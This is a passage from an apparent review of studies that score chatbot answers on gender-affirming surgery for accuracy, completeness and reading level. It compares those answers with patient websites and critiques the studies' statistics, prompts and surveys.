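The ranking is also hard to interpret because Microsoft built Bing's chatbot on GPT-4, so two of the three products may have been running versions of the same model. Differences between those two could come from the hidden instructions each company gives its chatbot, from web search or from limits on length. Deb and colleagues also used GPT-4 through another company's website, which may have added its own instructions, so knowing the model's name is not enough to know what a patient would see.

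Cultural sensitivity and medical accuracy need separate scores. Suppose a patient who has had a blood clot asks about oestrogen. One reply might use her preferred terms but omit the clot risk, while another might explain the risk correctly but brusquely. The second is safer, though a patient who feels insulted may stop reading before she reaches the warning. An overall ranking can't show how often a panel had to choose between sensitivity and accuracy.

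The study of frequently asked questions by Rothchild, Jung and Ricci has the broadest subject of the group, gender-affirming surgery in general. Campos and colleagues cite it in a batch of 13 papers to support the statement that ChatGPT's educational content is accessible compared with traditional online resources. Another paper in the batch tested ChatGPT on an examination for trainee orthopaedic surgeons, which has nothing to do with patient education. The citation therefore doesn't show what Rothchild and colleagues found, how many questions they asked or how they scored the answers.

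### Whether the old results still hold

The chatbots that patients use in late 2026 run on much more capable models than the ones these panels graded. None of the OpenAI models named in the studies of gender-affirming care is newer than GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024. Snee and colleagues write only "ChatGPT" in their late-2024 abstract, which could mean GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

*Evaluation of the accuracy and readability of large language model responses*, the 2025 study of menopause and hormone therapy, tested an older and a newer model on the same questions, which helps check whether old scores can be treated as a minimum for newer models. The table shows the share of answers that its reviewers rated accurate, with the number of answers worked out from the percentages.

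| Model | 20 patient questions | 15 clinician questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 70% (14) | 60% (9) |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 60% (12) | 67% (10) |
| Gemini | 30% (6) | 47% (7) |
| OpenEvidence | not tested | 60% (9) |

The newer ChatGPT did worse by two answers on patients' questions and better by one on clinicians' questions, differences that chance could easily produce. The only clear difference on patients' questions was between Gemini and ChatGPT 3.5, with Gemini's odds of an accurate answer about a fifth as high.

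The study gives no sign that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 on this subject, though with so few questions it could have missed a moderate improvement. It also doesn't show that progress has stalled, because both versions of ChatGPT were already old when the study came out in December 2025. And reviewers could call an answer accurate but incomplete, a category the abstract doesn't report separately, so a model that makes fewer mistakes but leaves more out could get the same score as its predecessor.

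Studies from 2026 use somewhat newer models but don't settle the matter. Işıktekin and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4.5 about breast augmentation in general, and OpenAI had released that model about 16 months before their paper appeared.

*Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care*, from October 2026, used DISCERN to grade four chatbots on three prompts about skin-cancer treatment. Claude averaged 43.67, ChatGPT 40.33, Copilot 36.00 and Gemini 35.67. All four are below 48, the total for a text that gets the middle mark on every question. The study still describes current models as highly capable of producing relevant answers. A relevant answer can still score low if it lacks the stated aims, dates and sources that earn DISCERN points. The ranking means little because there were only three prompts, and Claude's 3.3-point lead over ChatGPT was smaller than the variation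 in every chatbot's own scores except Gemini's.

Snee's 8.8 and the 55% from Ankara apply to the products tested, on the days they were tested, and are not estimates for a chatbot in late 2026. Factual errors have probably become less common since then, because newer models have broader knowledge and many can search the web before answering, but the size of the decrease is unknown for gender-affirming care.

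Some of the faults the graders described have less to do with a model's ability. A more capable chatbot still can't tailor advice to a patient's body or medical history unless she describes them, on her own or when prompted. Better recall won't settle a dispute between surgeons about technique, although a good reply can mention it. Whether a chatbot describes gender dysphoria as a disorder depends largely on how its developer trains it, which can change in either direction. These faults are worth checking for in any new model, whatever its general test scores.

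Researchers could make a direct comparison quickly by taking the ten replies that Snee and colleagues collected in 2024, putting the same ten questions to a current chatbot three times each, and shuffling all 40 replies together. A single panel would then score them without knowing which were old. Scoring them together matters because graders' standards change, and a reply that impressed a surgeon in 2024 may look ordinary to her now. The panel should also record each serious error separately, since 30 new replies would be enough to catch a common error but too few to measure a rare one.

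## Chatbot text compared with patient information websites

Patients who don't ask a chatbot about an operation usually search the web, so several teams have scored ChatGPT's text and ordinary web pages on the same scale. Comparing the two makes a clinician's strictness matter less, because a strict grader will mark both texts down. But the result depends heavily on which web pages a team chooses and how it prompts the chatbot.

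### The mEQIP checklist

The two studies that compared ChatGPT with websites most directly both used mEQIP. Charvet-Berard, Chopard and Perneger (2008), in *Measuring quality of patient information documents with an expanded EQIP scale*, created the 36-item version by adding 16 items to an older list of 20. They used 25 leaflets from a Swiss university hospital to settle the scoring rules, then two assessors independently rated another 48 and agreed closely. The leaflets did poorly. Only 7% gave adequate figures for risks, and none cited evidence.

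Graders answer yes or no to each item on content, identification and structure, and each yes earns a point. Lo Torto, Mori and colleagues (2023), in *Gender dysphoria*, applied the list to 20 websites about gender surgery and reported how many met each item. The table shows a selection of these counts.

| Item | Domain | Websites that met it, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the treatment | Content | 20 |
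| Alternatives, including no treatment | Content | 15 |
| Risks and side effects in words | Content | 13 |
| Steps of the procedure | Content | 10 |
| How staff would deal with complications | Content | 6 |
| Warning signs a patient could notice | Content | 3 |
| Risks and side effects in numbers | Content | 1 |
| Date of issue or revision | Identification | 17 |
| Short bibliography of the evidence | Identification | 3 |
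| Short sentences | Structure | 20 |
| Balance between risks and benefits | Structure | 7 |
| Space for the reader's notes | Structure | 2 |

Every item on the checklist carries the same weight, so a blank space for notes scores as much as a list of warning signs. Like DISCERN, the checklist mostly assesses whether something is present, not whether it is correct. *Using the Ensuring Quality Information for Patients Tool to Assess Patient Information*, a study of appendicitis websites, addressed this by adding its own questions and recording the death and complication rates that each site gave.

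### ChatGPT-4 against the plastic surgeons' pages

Campos and colleagues gave a point only for answers that were both correct and complete. Four specialists in top surgery scored ChatGPT-4's replies and the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' web pages on the same operations. The paper reports averages for the whole checklist and for content. The middle row of this table is the difference between the two.

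| Part of the checklist | Maximum | Society's pages | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 18 | 7.25 | 17 |
| Identification and structure | 18 | 11.25 | 9 |
| Total | 36 | 18.5 | 26 |

ChatGPT's lead came entirely from content. On the other 18 items, which cover identification and structure, the society's pages scored 2.25 points higher. ChatGPT may have led on one of those two domains but not both, so Campos and colleagues' statement that it had higher scores "across all domains" can't be right.

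The paper doesn't give separate scores for those two domains, so it is hard to say how much the society's lead matters. The lead could come from a logo and a tidy layout, which are of little use to patients, or from a revision date, which helps them judge whether the advice is current.

Without the missing breakdown, it is also hard to check the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT's information may be easier to understand. The items on everyday language, short sentences and clarity all count toward the structure score. ChatGPT might have done well on them and lost points on other items, but the published scores don't show that.

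### What an effect size of 13 measures

Campos and colleagues report an effect size (Cohen's d) of 13 for the difference in total scores. Here, Cohen's d is the average difference between the two sources divided by the standard deviation of the graders' differences. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

The paper doesn't list each grader's scores, but the differences can be worked out from the published figures. If each grader gave each source a whole-number total, two graders must have put ChatGPT 7 points ahead and two must have put it 8 points ahead. The mean difference is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 0.577, and dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives 12.99. A paired t-test on these differences gives p = 0.000125, as printed. For content, the differences must be 9, 10, 10 and 10, which also give the printed p-value, 0.000037.

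The effect size of 13 is large because the four graders nearly agreed. All four read the same replies and the same web pages, so the calculation doesn't measure how much ChatGPT's text would change on another day or with another user. Even a trivial lead can produce a large effect size. If the graders had put ChatGPT ahead by 1, 1, 1 and 2 points out of 36, the effect size would still be 2.5 and the result would still be statistically significant (p = 0.015).

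The reconstruction also shows that every grader scored the society's pages one to three points higher on the 18 items outside content, which cover identification and structure. This follows because each grader put the chatbot's text ahead by at least 9 points on content but by at most 8 in total. A t-test on the society's lead on those 18 items gives a p-value of about 0.003 or 0.018, depending on which grader gave which difference, so that lead was also significant by the paper's own standard.

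The paper's confidence intervals are too narrow. Its interval for content, 9.26 to 10.24, matches a formula meant for large samples. The usual method for four graders gives 8.95 to 10.55. For the total, the paper reports 6.75 to 8.25, and the usual method gives 6.58 to 8.42. These corrections don't change the finding that these four graders preferred these replies overall.

Campos and colleagues acknowledge part of this, saying the effect size looks unrealistically large because the sample was small and the differences were almost identical. They interpret the narrow interval as a sign that the graders were consistent. Their conclusion still lists "a larger effect size" among ChatGPT's achievements.

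### Eighteen questions that only ChatGPT received

The prompts are a bigger problem than the statistics. They were the checklist's own content items, so ChatGPT could lose a content point only by answering a direct question badly, while the society lost one whenever its writers had left out a subject.

A chatbot's answer depends on the question, which matters most for subjects that websites tend to skip. Only three of the 20 sites that Lo Torto and colleagues graded mentioned warning signs, and only one gave figures for risks. A chatbot asked about warning signs will almost certainly list some, but a patient who types "tell me about top surgery" may get a reply without any and may not know to ask.

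The gap was smaller in a study that did not give chatbots this advantage. Raquepo and colleagues used the same search phrases for chatbots and websites, and found average DISCERN scores of 51.9 for the chatbots' text on phalloplasty and 46.9 for the websites. That 5-point lead is about 8% of the DISCERN range, while ChatGPT's 7.5-point lead in the top-surgery study is about 21% of the mEQIP range. The two studies covered different operations and used different models and scales, so the prompts may explain only some of the difference between these leads.

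One argument for the Iowa design is that chatbots are meant to answer follow-up questions. A patient can ask a chatbot what a spreading bruise means even if a web page doesn't mention bruises. The result of 17 out of 18 is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT-4 could give answers that specialists accepted when it was asked the right questions. A clinic could therefore give patients the 18 questions to ask.

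The study would need another arm to show what happens without the list. The researchers could ask ChatGPT one open question in a new conversation, save the reply, and have the graders score it on all 36 items. They could repeat this with, say, 20 people who are considering surgery, each typing whatever they normally would. The gap between those scores and the 17 would show how much the prompts contributed.

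The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' website divides its information on each operation among several pages. Under the title *Chest Masculinization Surgery*, for example, one page covers risks and another describes the marking of the chest, the anaesthetic and two ways of removing the tissue. Campos and colleagues cite one web address for each operation and don't say whether the graders read the linked pages. If the graders read only the cited page, the society would have lost points for leaving out information that was on the linked pages.

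Campos and colleagues list as limitations the single institution, the four graders and the single version of ChatGPT, and add that ChatGPT's answers can vary. They say that using a new account reduced bias from earlier prompts, but this removes only the effect of past conversations, not the effect of the prompts' wording. They come closer to the main difficulty in the abstract, where they call for studies of "freely generated responses". They chose the society's pages because their department relies heavily on its handouts. That is a sensible reason for a department deciding what to give patients, but a weaker basis for conclusions about online information in general.

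### When the graders must decide what is correct

Requiring a correct answer makes the checklist stricter, but it also brings the graders' own views into the score. Two of the content items are about the benefits of treatment and quality of life. The society's current page on chest masculinization says there is not enough research to tell whether the operation will improve or worsen a patient's mental health. It adds that some patients regret surgery, but nobody has good figures on how many. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Chest Feminization Surgery* has nearly the same wording. Lo Torto and colleagues, who are also plastic surgeons, write that studies have linked gender-affirming surgery to better mental health.

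A grader who shares their view might mark the society's caution as incomplete, while one who agrees with the society might mark down a chatbot answer for presenting an unproven benefit as certain. Both would be following the rule, and readers couldn't tell from a total out of 36 which of them had done the scoring. The society may also have changed its pages since the study, so the graders may not have seen this exact wording.

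### Ninety-three websites on metoidioplasty

Hirpara and colleagues used a much larger comparison group. They searched for "metoidioplasty" on Google, Yahoo and Bing and took the first 100 results from each. After they removed duplicates, photo libraries, irrelevant pages and sites that charge a fee, 93 websites remained. Their mean score was 18.6 out of 36, with a standard deviation of 4.8 and a range from 7 to 33.

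ChatGPT scored 29, the second-highest result. It earned 17 of the 18 points for content, 2 of 6 for identification and 10 of 12 for structure. The websites averaged 7.9 for content, leaving 10.7 for the other two domains combined, where ChatGPT scored 12. Content accounted for about nine of the ten points between ChatGPT and the average website, much as in the study of top surgery. But here ChatGPT was also slightly ahead on the remaining items, where the Iowa graders had put it behind. Its score on those items seems to depend on the grader, the version or the format of the text.

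Both studies report a content score of 17, but its meaning depends on the prompts. If Hirpara and colleagues asked one general question, the score would be strong evidence that ChatGPT covers the important subjects without being asked about each one, but if they also worked through the checklist, it would have the same weakness as the Iowa result. In their abstract, they say only that they queried ChatGPT for information related to metoidioplasty.

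The type of website made some difference. Health departments averaged 22.3, hospitals 19.0 and private practices 17.8, while encyclopaedias and academic institutions came last with 16.0. The sample also included research articles, which nobody writes for patients, but at 18.2 they barely lowered the average. Only two websites scored above 27. (The abstract gives this as 6%, but two out of 93 is 2%.)

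One website scored 33 points, four more than ChatGPT. A patient whose surgeon sent her the link would have had a better source than ChatGPT on this measure, but a patient searching alone would have had to pick it out of 93 websites without a checklist. For her, the average website is the fairer comparison, although many people read more than one page, and a second page can fill gaps in the first.

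Hirpara and colleagues conclude that chatbots may be "efficient and reliable alternatives" for people trying to understand complex medical information. A single total score can't establish reliability, which would require a chatbot to score about 29 consistently across different users and question wordings.

### How weak the websites were

Other audits suggest that both teams were comparing ChatGPT with poor material. For *Quality Assessment of Online Resources for Gender-affirming Surgery* (2023), Berry, Fazilat and colleagues collected the top 100 results for four general search terms in May 2023. Two researchers gave each result an overall DISCERN rating from 1 to 5, and a surgeon settled the larger disagreements. The average was 3.2, which indicates potentially important shortcomings. About 20% of the results had serious shortcomings, and about 17% had minimal ones.

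Only 60 of the 100 results were meant for patients. The rest came from insurers (17), sites for health professionals (12) and news outlets (11). An insurer's policy on facial surgery will score poorly as a guide to treatment choices because it wasn't written for that purpose, so the pages for patients may have scored higher than 3.2. Berry and colleagues don't report separate quality scores for those pages, 51 of which came from hospitals and practices that provide care.

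Fotouhi and colleagues looked at the pages Google linked to 90 common questions. The pages' median DISCERN score was 42, on a scale from 16 to 80. *Gender affirmation surgery*, a conference abstract, examined the first 200 Google results and found a critical lack of information about who is suitable for surgery and what assessments come before it. Patients need that information early to know whether they can have the operation.

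The 20 websites in the audit by Lo Torto and colleagues did somewhat better, with a reported average mEQIP score of 22.5. That figure is a little uncertain, because the paper's counts for each item add up to 22.3 and its averages for each type of website work out at 20.2. Seven of the 20 sites scored 26 or more, which the team treated as a high score. ChatGPT-4's 26 in the top-surgery study would have just qualified. The plastic surgeons' pages scored 18.5, close to the average metoidioplasty website and well below the better sites in the Rome sample.

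These comparisons across studies are rough, because some teams mark more generously than others and scores depend on the checklist used. Kasper, Lühnen and colleagues (2023), in *MAPPinfo*, scored about 50 pieces of health information from Austria, Germany and Switzerland on both the 36-item EQIP and a newer 19-item checklist, built only on criteria with an ethical or research justification. The material averaged 67% on EQIP, equivalent to 24 out of 36 points, but only 30% on the newer checklist.

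Kasper and colleagues designed the new checklist, so they had a reason to emphasise the contrast, but their criteria are still relevant to a patient choosing an operation. The criteria include whether a text presents benefits and harms adequately, and whether it covers what happens without treatment and how uncertain the evidence is. Nobody has published scores on this checklist for chatbot text about gender-affirming surgery, and they are hard to predict from the 26 out of 36.

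### What "better than the website" establishes

Two teams, each studying a different operation, found that ChatGPT's text covered more of what patients need to know than the pages they compared it with. In both studies, ChatGPT scored more than nine points higher on content, out of 18, which is too large a gap for lenient grading to explain. A clinic that hands out a page scoring 7.25 on content should improve it, regardless of the clinic's view of chatbots.

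The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT's text is good enough to rely on. If a website omits the warning signs of a blood clot and a chatbot lists three of the four, the chatbot's answer is better, but a patient with the fourth sign is still in danger. A wrong statement can also do more harm than a missing one, because a patient who finds nothing about stopping a medicine may call the clinic, while one who finds a confidently worded wrong answer may follow it. Campos and colleagues recommend using chatbots alongside a surgeon's advice, not in place of it.

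A surgeon can also read a published page once, correct it and know what every patient will see, which she can't do with a chatbot's replies. A total score barely reflects this advantage.

A clinic could combine the two sources by asking a chatbot the 18 content questions, having a surgeon correct the answers, and publishing them with a date, references and the name of the person responsible. If the page kept ChatGPT's 17 points for content and matched the society's 11.25 for the rest, it would score 28.25, more than either source alone.

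Chatbot text is also less distinct from website text now that many chatbots search the web. Some of their replies about top surgery may draw on the same pages that did worse in this comparison, in which case improving those pages would help patients who only use chatbots.

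## Reading level and attempts to lower it

An answer about top surgery can be correct and complete but still too hard for many patients to read. Most teams that checked reading difficulty used a readability formula, which gives its result as a US school grade. Sixth-grade pupils are 11 or 12 years old, grade 12 is the last year of high school, and grade 16 corresponds to the end of a four-year degree.

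### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

The best-known formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores 7.8 + 21.24 − 15.59, or about 13.5, which is university level. With 12 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, it scores 4.68 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about 6.8. Shorter words account for slightly more of the drop than shorter sentences do.

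J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues fitted these numbers for the US Navy in 1975, using sailors' understanding of passages from training manuals. Patients reading about their own treatment often know its vocabulary. A man who has injected testosterone for three years knows the word, but because it has four syllables, using it in place of a one-syllable word in a 12-word sentence raises the grade by almost three. Short technical words such as "flap" and "graft" count as easy, though someone considering phalloplasty may need to be told that a flap, unlike a graft, is moved with its own blood supply.

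Layout can distort the score too. Chatbots often use bulleted lists, and some calculators end a sentence only at a full stop. A list of eight unpunctuated five-word items then counts as one 40-word sentence and scores 13.65 grades higher than if each item were counted separately. The formula also doesn't account for headings, diagrams or whether the text is true.

### Sixth grade or eighth

Campos and colleagues report that the American Medical Association recommends a sixth-grade level or lower for patient materials, but they did not measure the reading level of their own ChatGPT answers. The target attributed to the US National Institutes of Health differs between papers. Yi and colleagues give it as eighth grade. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials*, give it as sixth, as does *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of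 Online Patient Education Materials*, a study of breast surgery. Whether a text at grade 7.5 meets the NIH target therefore depends on which paper a team cites.

Estimates of the average American adult's reading level also vary. *Comparative Analysis of Readability Levels of Hand Surgery Patient Information* puts it at eighth grade, while Shah, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriateness of ChatGPT Responses Adjusted for Patient Literacy*, put it at sixth. Either way, a text written at the average level would be too hard for roughly half of adults, which is a good reason to aim lower.

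### How hard the unprompted answers are

In the study by Snee and colleagues, ChatGPT's ten answers about mastectomy had an average reading level of grade 16.0, with a spread of 1. That is ten grades above the American Medical Association's limit. Physicians scored the same answers 8.8 for accuracy. The abstract doesn't name the readability formula. If it was Flesch-Kincaid and the sentences averaged 20 words, the words must have averaged about two syllables each, which is dense even for medical writing.

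Raquepo and colleagues measured the reading level of phalloplasty texts with SMOG (Simple Measure of Gobbledygook), which is based on words of three or more syllables. The hand-calculated version takes the square root of the number of such words in 30 sentences and adds 3. A text that uses "phalloplasty" once in every sentence, with no other long words, scores about 8.5, so the operation's name alone puts it above the eighth-grade target. SMOG also tends to give higher grades than Flesch-Kincaid because its inventor calibrated it to predict full comprehension.

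Every type of source averaged above an eighth-grade reading level. The abstract's statement that "website readability was higher" than that of the chatbots is ambiguous, because a higher SMOG score means a harder text, while higher readability usually means an easier one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and the abstract doesn't include the grade levels.

The chatbots scored higher than the websites on both parts of the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), a checklist that gives separate percentages for understandability and actionability. Understandability covers qualities such as plain wording and clear organisation, and actionability covers whether the text tells readers what to do. The websites were understandable but had too little actionable content. A reading grade level doesn't measure whether a text explains, for example, when a patient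 recovering from phalloplasty should call the surgeon.

Ordinary web pages are also too hard to read. Those Yi and colleagues collected averaged grade 12.66, and Miller, Rezaei and Ganor (2024) reached the same conclusion about vaginoplasty pages in *Gender-affirming vaginoplasty online resources exceed patient health literacy*. Snee's grade of 16.0 for ChatGPT's default answers suggests they could be even harder, although Snee's and Yi's teams covered different operations and may have used different readability formulas.

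Patient materials written by language models on other subjects are also hard to read. Li and colleagues reviewed 30 studies in which models wrote new patient materials, none of them on gender-affirming care. Even when they took the lowest grade for each record across models and readability formulas, only 3 of 37 records were at sixth-grade level or below. On the least favourable measurements, 25 were at college level or above. The studies used 12 readability tools, so two published grades may differ only because they came from different tools.

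### Eight models rewrite the web pages

Yi and colleagues prompted eight models to simplify the web pages to an eighth-grade reading level. The abstract reports the three best results.

| Text | Mean grade | Standard deviation | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web pages | 12.66 | 2.54 | — |
| Google Gemini | 8.39 | 1.49 | −4.27 |
| Anthropic Claude | 9.53 | 1.85 | −3.13 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 10.19 | 1.83 | −2.47 |

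Gemini's versions came close to the target reading level on average, but individual pages varied. If scores followed a bell curve, about 40% of Gemini's versions were at grade 8.0 or lower, compared with about 12% of ChatGPT 4's. Only about 5% of Gemini's were at 6.0 or lower. A clinic would need to check each rewrite rather than rely on the average.

The models also had to estimate the reading level of the texts, and their errors were larger for feminizing and facial procedures. This was hard for models of that period because they processed text in fragments that don't match syllables, and they couldn't reliably count syllables without running a program. For a clinic that wants an eighth-grade leaflet, a readability calculator is a more reliable check than the chatbot's own estimate.

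The models missed the target reading level by more when simplifying answers about genital procedures. Yi and colleagues warn that models are "prone to variability and bias", but vocabulary may explain much of the difference. "Breast removal" can replace "mastectomy", while "metoidioplasty" has six syllables and no everyday equivalent. A writer can define the term once and then say "the operation", and a model could do the same if prompted to.

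### Changing the prompt

Patients can ask ChatGPT for a simpler answer. *Assessing ChatGPT responses to frequently asked patient questions in reconstructive urology* partly tested that approach. ChatGPT-4o's answers to its 125 questions averaged 3.63 out of 5 on DISCERN, 85.3% for understandability and 37.2% for actionability, at a college-graduate reading level. All four measures improved when the researchers changed the prompt for incontinence, one of the six areas studied. The study's summary doesn't confirm that any of the other areas was gender-affirming surgery, so the results are useful only as a comparison.

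The same lead author repeated the method on cancer and published the details. In *Optimizing ChatGPT*, Alshak, Higgins and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-4o 45 questions about prostate, bladder and kidney cancer. They also asked each question with a long instruction in front, telling the model to answer "as if talking to a 10-year-old", use short words and sentences, and explain how each treatment works, its benefits and risks, and what would happen without it. In the same instruction, they asked for sources and a practical tool such as a checklist.

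| Measure | Plain question | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade (median) | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Flesch Reading Ease (median, higher is easier) | 42 | 71.7 |
| DISCERN (mean, out of 5) | 3.42 | 4.47 |
| Actionability | 25.6% | 84.2% |
| Misinformation (mean, 1 is none) | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Answers with major misinformation | 2 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Words per answer (median) | 1,058 | 705 |

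The new answers' Flesch-Kincaid grade of 5.3 meets the sixth-grade target, but their Reading Ease score of 71.7 corresponds to seventh grade on the paper's scale. Both formulas use words per sentence and syllables per word, with different weights, so the two scores together give a rough estimate of those counts. By this estimate, the original answers had about 12 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word, and the simpler ones had about 8 and 1.5. The estimate treats the median scores as if they came from one typical answer. On these figures, ChatGPT's sentences were already fairly short, and about two-thirds of the improvement came from shorter words.

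Alshak and colleagues wrote their prompt to fix the faults their graders had found, so the gains in DISCERN and actionability partly reflect the model following instructions, as with the checklist prompts in the top-surgery study. The prompt is still useful, because a patient deciding on an operation should hear what happens if she declines it.

The claim that simplifying did not increase misinformation is too confident. The average score got slightly worse (p = 0.06), and the number of answers with major errors rose from two to three. With 45 questions, the study could easily have missed a real increase, and its two graders agreed only fairly well on what counted as misinformation (a kappa of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). The results support a weaker claim, that any increase was probably small compared with the improvement in reading level.

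Asking ChatGPT to write for a child can also cause problems that readability formulas don't detect. In January 2024 Shah and colleagues entered 44 urology prompts into ChatGPT 3.5, adding "Explain it to me like I am in sixth grade." Of the answers about low testosterone, 91% told the reader to seek a parent's advice. Two in five of the infertility answers called intercourse a "baby-making game". Most of the answers about sperm retrieval opened by promising to keep things simple.

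Transgender adults also ask about testosterone and storing sperm, and many have already had to persuade professionals that they know what they want. An answer that tells a 35-year-old to ask her parents could discourage her from using the chatbot or the clinic. Newer models are less likely to take a grade-level instruction so literally. Asking for "plain words for an adult" would still be safer, as would having someone check the tone as well as the reading level.

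### What a simpler version leaves out

Simplifying surgical information carries a particular risk because complications tend to have long names. A model can lower the grade of a phalloplasty page by explaining "urethral fistula" as a small hole that leaks urine, or by deleting the sentence that mentions it. The abstract by Yi and colleagues reports grades before and after simplification but no check on which facts were kept, so Gemini's grade of 8.39 could reflect careful rewording or the removal of some risks.

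Studies in other specialties have had mixed results. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, experts scored three chatbots' materials on uncommon retinal diseases for accuracy and completeness. Versions at a seventh-grade level scored about the same as versions with no set level, and drew far fewer complaints about jargon. The omission the experts named most often in the seventh-grade versions was long-term surveillance. An answer about oestrogen with the same gap would leave out the years of blood tests, and the patient might not notice.

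A shoulder-surgery study by Liu (2025) found that three models produced readable leaflets for patients awaiting an operation, but the leaflets left out other treatments and the risks of not having surgery. The models wrote new text, so simplification may not have caused these omissions, but readability scores did not reflect them.

Lost content is harder to measure than syllables. *Bridging the Health Literacy Gap for Patients With Oral Cancer* compared AI-simplified leaflets with the originals partly by using software to count how many sentences had a close enough match in the other version, based on shared runs of three to five characters. Two experts also reviewed the text. The paper concludes that the models kept the meaning. The experts' review supports this better than character matching, which is weak evidence because changing "haemorrhage" to "bleeding" lowers the match, while deleting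 the word "not" barely affects it.

Before simplifying a page on gender-affirming surgery, a team could list its facts, such as each complication, each warning sign and the length of each restriction. Two surgeons would then mark each fact as present, missing or changed in the new version. *Assessing the accuracy and readability of ChatGPT 4.0's original and simplified responses*, a hip-surgery study, shows how to keep the marking fair. ChatGPT produced a simplified version and a sixth-grade version of each of 30 answers, and two surgeons assessed all 90 texts without being told which prompt had produced which.

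### Whether patients understand more

None of the gender-affirming studies that measured reading level reports testing whether patients understood the text. A PEMAT understandability score of 85.3% means that raters judged the answers to meet about that share of the checklist's items, not that patients understood 85.3% of the text. Li and colleagues found no patient involvement in the evaluations they reviewed, and Campos and colleagues call for research on how real users interpret and apply chatbot answers.

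A comprehension test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign people considering top surgery to read either ChatGPT's usual answer or a sixth-grade version, then take the text away and ask what they would do if one side of the chest suddenly swelled. If 60% answered correctly after the usual version and 80% after the simpler one, about 80 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Adding a third version at around grade 9 would show whether simplifying further to grade 6 improves comprehension. If readers did as well with the grade 9 version, a clinic could keep some of the longer words patients will hear from their surgeon.

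## What patients and lay readers reported

Clinicians can spot a missing complication, but they are poor judges of whether a newcomer would understand an answer because they already know the vocabulary. A study in Rome had trainee surgeons and people outside health care rate ChatGPT's answers. A US survey asked transgender people whether they used ChatGPT to learn about surgery and what they thought of it.

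### Thirty raters in Rome

Grippaudo and colleagues had 15 residents and 15 lay raters score the answers on phalloplasty and top surgery in separate EQIP surveys. The ratings predate GPT-4, so the answers came from a GPT-3.5 model.

The results were similar for both operations, with adequate overall quality. Structure, which covers how simply and accessibly a text presents information, scored high. Content was only sufficient, and identification was poor because the answers had no revision dates, references or named authors.

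The abstract describes these results in words, without scores, and doesn't separate the residents from the lay raters, which was the most useful comparison in the design. If the residents gave an answer 9 out of 18 for content and the lay raters gave it 15, the average of 12 would look sufficient, even though the people who knew more about the operation thought half the content was missing. With only 15 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the groups agreed.

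The identification result is the easiest to trust, since anyone can see whether a reply includes a date or a reference. Hirpara and colleagues gave ChatGPT 2 out of 6 points for identification, which is consistent with this result. But the result may be the most outdated part of the study, because ChatGPT could not search the web in February 2023 and many chatbots now link to the pages they use.

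The lower content rating from Grippaudo and colleagues may reflect the questions, the older model or the raters. They acknowledge that a different number of questions, or different wording, could have improved the score. ChatGPT scored 17 out of 18 for content in two later studies, one of which used the checklist's own items as prompts.

### Fourteen people out of 207

*Exploring the role of ChatGPT in decision making for gender-affirming surgery*, by Koss and colleagues in San Francisco, is a survey from January 2024. The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to speak English, live in the United States, be at least 18 and report a current gender different from the one assigned at birth. The team also selected partly for stated interest in health topics. The survey took about five minutes and paid $1.10.

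The 207 participants had an average age of 30, and 40.6% were non-binary, 29.5% were transgender men and 13% were transgender women. Although 89% expressed some interest in surgery, many were not close to having it. On a scale from 0 to 10, average interest was 8.4 among transgender men and 7.6 among transgender women, but only 4.4 among non-binary participants, the largest group.

The survey asked for each person's primary source of information about surgery.

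| Primary source | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Online forums and communities, such as Reddit | 24.6% |
| Medical websites | 21.3% |
| Social media | 17.4% |
| Healthcare professionals | 15.0% |
| Personal stories | 13.5% |

While 73% had used ChatGPT, only 6.7% (about 14 people) had used it to learn about gender-affirming surgery. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error would put that share between about 4% and 11%.

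Among those who had used ChatGPT for this purpose, 80% reported moderate to high trust in it, but 70% called its information only moderately or slightly useful. Forty percent said it had a positive influence on their decision-making, a finding emphasized in the paper. Sixty percent would recommend it to others considering surgery, and 25% thought its information was comparable to advice from healthcare providers.

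The paper doesn't give the number of people behind these percentages, and 14 doesn't fit. Ten people out of 14 is 71%, and no whole number out of 14 comes to 40% or 80%. Ten respondents would fit those figures but not the 25%. Twenty would fit them all, but that would be nearly 10% of the sample. If ten people answered, four of them reported a positive influence (40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 74%). If 20 answered, the interval would still be 19% to 64%. Koss and colleagues acknowledge that the small number limits their results, yet they conclude that ChatGPT "had a positive impact on patient education".

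They also suggest that patients prefer sources with pictures, human contact and people they can relate to. That is plausible, but the survey didn't ask people why they ranked ChatGPT below other sources. Timing could explain some of the gap, because ChatGPT had been available for only 14 months and anyone who researched surgery before its release had to use something else.

The survey included attention checks, but its respondents came from a paid online panel and probably spend more time online than most patients, which could inflate the 73%. The panel could not have included someone who rarely goes online and gets all her information from her surgeon. The team also aimed for a sample that was about half White and half non-White, which adds variety but doesn't make the sample representative.

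### Easier sources and younger patients

A larger survey gives a better picture of the alternatives to ChatGPT. In *Social media and educational resources in masculinizing top surgery*, Adebagbo, Park, Fanning and colleagues (2025) reported 464 responses from gender-diverse people, over half of them aged 18 to 25. The youngest group had less education, was less likely to have had top surgery, and more often preferred sources not written by experts.

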